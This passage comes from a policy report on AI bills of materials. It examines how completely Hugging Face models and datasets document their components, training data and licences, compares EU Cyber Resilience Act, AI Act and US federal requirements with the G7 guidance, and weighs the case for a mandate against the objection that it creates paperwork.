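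The average score of 54 overstates how complete the lists are. The lowest-scoring list in the sample still got 46.6 points, less than 8 below the average, and the tool awards many of these points for information that it can fill in for almost any model.

Some of the gaps, however, probably come from the tool. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 lists. Yet *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face model cards, so the tool evidently missed information that many publishers had provided. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may have affected which fields appeared.

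The low figure for training data is more credible because other methods gave similar results. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 model cards by hand and found no information about training data in nearly 68%. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models (about 26%) to an identifiable dataset, even when they counted datasets declared by a model's ancestors. If the models trained on a poisoned dataset are typical, a search for that dataset would miss most of them.

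The datasets themselves are less well documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a study of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.47% described the source data. "Unknown" entries like the one for the tax-forum posts would therefore be common.

Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card of some kind, and 85% had an explicit licence. Among the models with more than 100 downloads that Erfan and colleagues studied, 73% had a licence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* reports an earlier finding that 37.8% of models on the hub had a machine-readable licence.

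Even a declared licence may be hard to rely on. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences, which allow broad reuse on conditions such as passing on the licence text. Only 4.2% of the models included the full text. The missing text makes the terms of reuse less certain, even if a bill of materials copies every label correctly, but it doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

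Few studies have checked the accuracy of AI bills of materials. *AIGen* (2026) tested a tool that combines logs of training runs with text from a language model. Its developers rated 59% of 124 fields as error-free and another 32% as having only minor omissions. These figures are preliminary because the developers judged their own tool's output and covered just eight projects. For conventional software, *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study in which generated bills of materials consistently missed components.

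A tool can record more when it runs during training than when it reads a finished model's page. Erfan and colleagues cite AIBoMGen, which generates a signed bill of materials during training and includes digests and details of the environment. Companies that use other people's models can't run such a tool during training. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that automated searches filled 40% of the fields for outside models in a 2024 trial at a large software company.

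### What laws and government policies require

The EU and the United States have taken different approaches, and few of their rules require a signature.

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation covering products with digital elements, including much commercial software. According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, Annex I requires manufacturers to keep a machine-readable list of a product's components from 11 December 2027, when most of the law takes effect. The law doesn't prescribe a format for the list. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that a separate duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours began on 11 September 2026.

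The EU law only requires the list to cover top-level dependencies, the components a product uses directly. If a product uses an agent framework and the framework uses LiteLLM, the list could legally omit LiteLLM. CISA's guidance is to list every dependency, including indirect ones. The EU law also lets manufacturers keep the list private, so customers may have to rely on the manufacturer to search it.

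The law also requires manufacturers to assess the product's risks, test its security regularly, and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) summarises the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models as technical documentation, copyright compliance and transparency about training data. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

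Article 53 doesn't require a CycloneDX or SPDX file, a signature, or digests of the training datasets. A company could learn from a public summary that a provider had used web forums, but couldn't search it for tax-forum's digest. Providers of free and open-source models must also publish the summary, but they are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* explains that a model falls into the systemic-risk group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or if the EU's AI Office designates it. For these models, Article 55 also requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, and adequate cybersecurity.

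Under the previous policy, US federal agencies had to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using certain third-party products, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The self-attestation was a form about the producer's development practices, unlike the cryptographic attestations that PyPI publishes for packages.

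*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued by the White House's budget director on 23 January 2026, withdrew the requirement for all agencies. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop their own risk-based assurance policies. They may still ask for the old form, or require producers by contract to supply a current bill of materials on request.

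The G7 group's May 2026 guidance on AI bills of materials recommends 50 elements, including digests of models and datasets, the origin of the data, licences, software dependencies and the signature of the bill's author. Authors should mark some missing values, such as an unavailable model digest, as unknown. The guidance is not mandatory, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

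| Rule or guidance | Record | Signature on the record | Check | Security outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
| AI Act, most general-purpose models | Required, with open-source exemptions | Not required | Not required by Article 53 | Not required by Article 53 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
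| US federal policy | Agency inventory required, supplier's list optional | Not required | Each agency sets its own | No common standard |
| G7 guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommends linking lists to security tools | None set |

### The case for a mandate, and the paperwork objection

The supplier does the work of documenting a model, but most of the benefit goes to customers who need to find a bad component later. Suppliers may also prefer not to disclose datasets that could help someone sue them. Voluntary documentation is therefore likely to remain patchy, and the low figures for training data are consistent with this. A mandate could make suppliers record the information while they still have it.

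It would also make lists more useful to each customer. A company with lists for half of its systems still has to investigate the other half by hand after every major attack. CISA argues that large organisations use too much software to manage the risks by hand.

Vought objects that the earlier American rules were unproven and burdensome, and that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". An agency might collect thousands of forms without using them to improve its security. The money spent on forms could have gone into testing software or fixing known weaknesses.

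Erfan and colleagues found that nearly all of 97,940 bills of materials had a filled description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description. An inspector who checked only that the field was filled would pass nearly all of them. A law that penalised every blank field would give suppliers a reason to add more placeholders or guess. An honest "unknown" is more useful because the customer can see where a search could fail.

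The objection is stronger against long forms about a supplier's general practices than against component lists. Vought's own memorandum keeps the inventory requirement, presumably because an agency can't protect software it doesn't know it has. But leaving suppliers' lists to individual contracts means some agencies may not have them when the next attack begins. Even an agency with a contract that entitles it to these lists might have to request them from dozens of suppliers during the attack.

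A mandate could focus on the fields that a search uses, such as exact versions, digests, parent models and datasets, and cover indirect dependencies. Customers or regulators could then run drills by naming a library version and asking a supplier which products contain it. A supplier that took a week to answer would be too slow for an attack like the one on LiteLLM, even if its list was complete.
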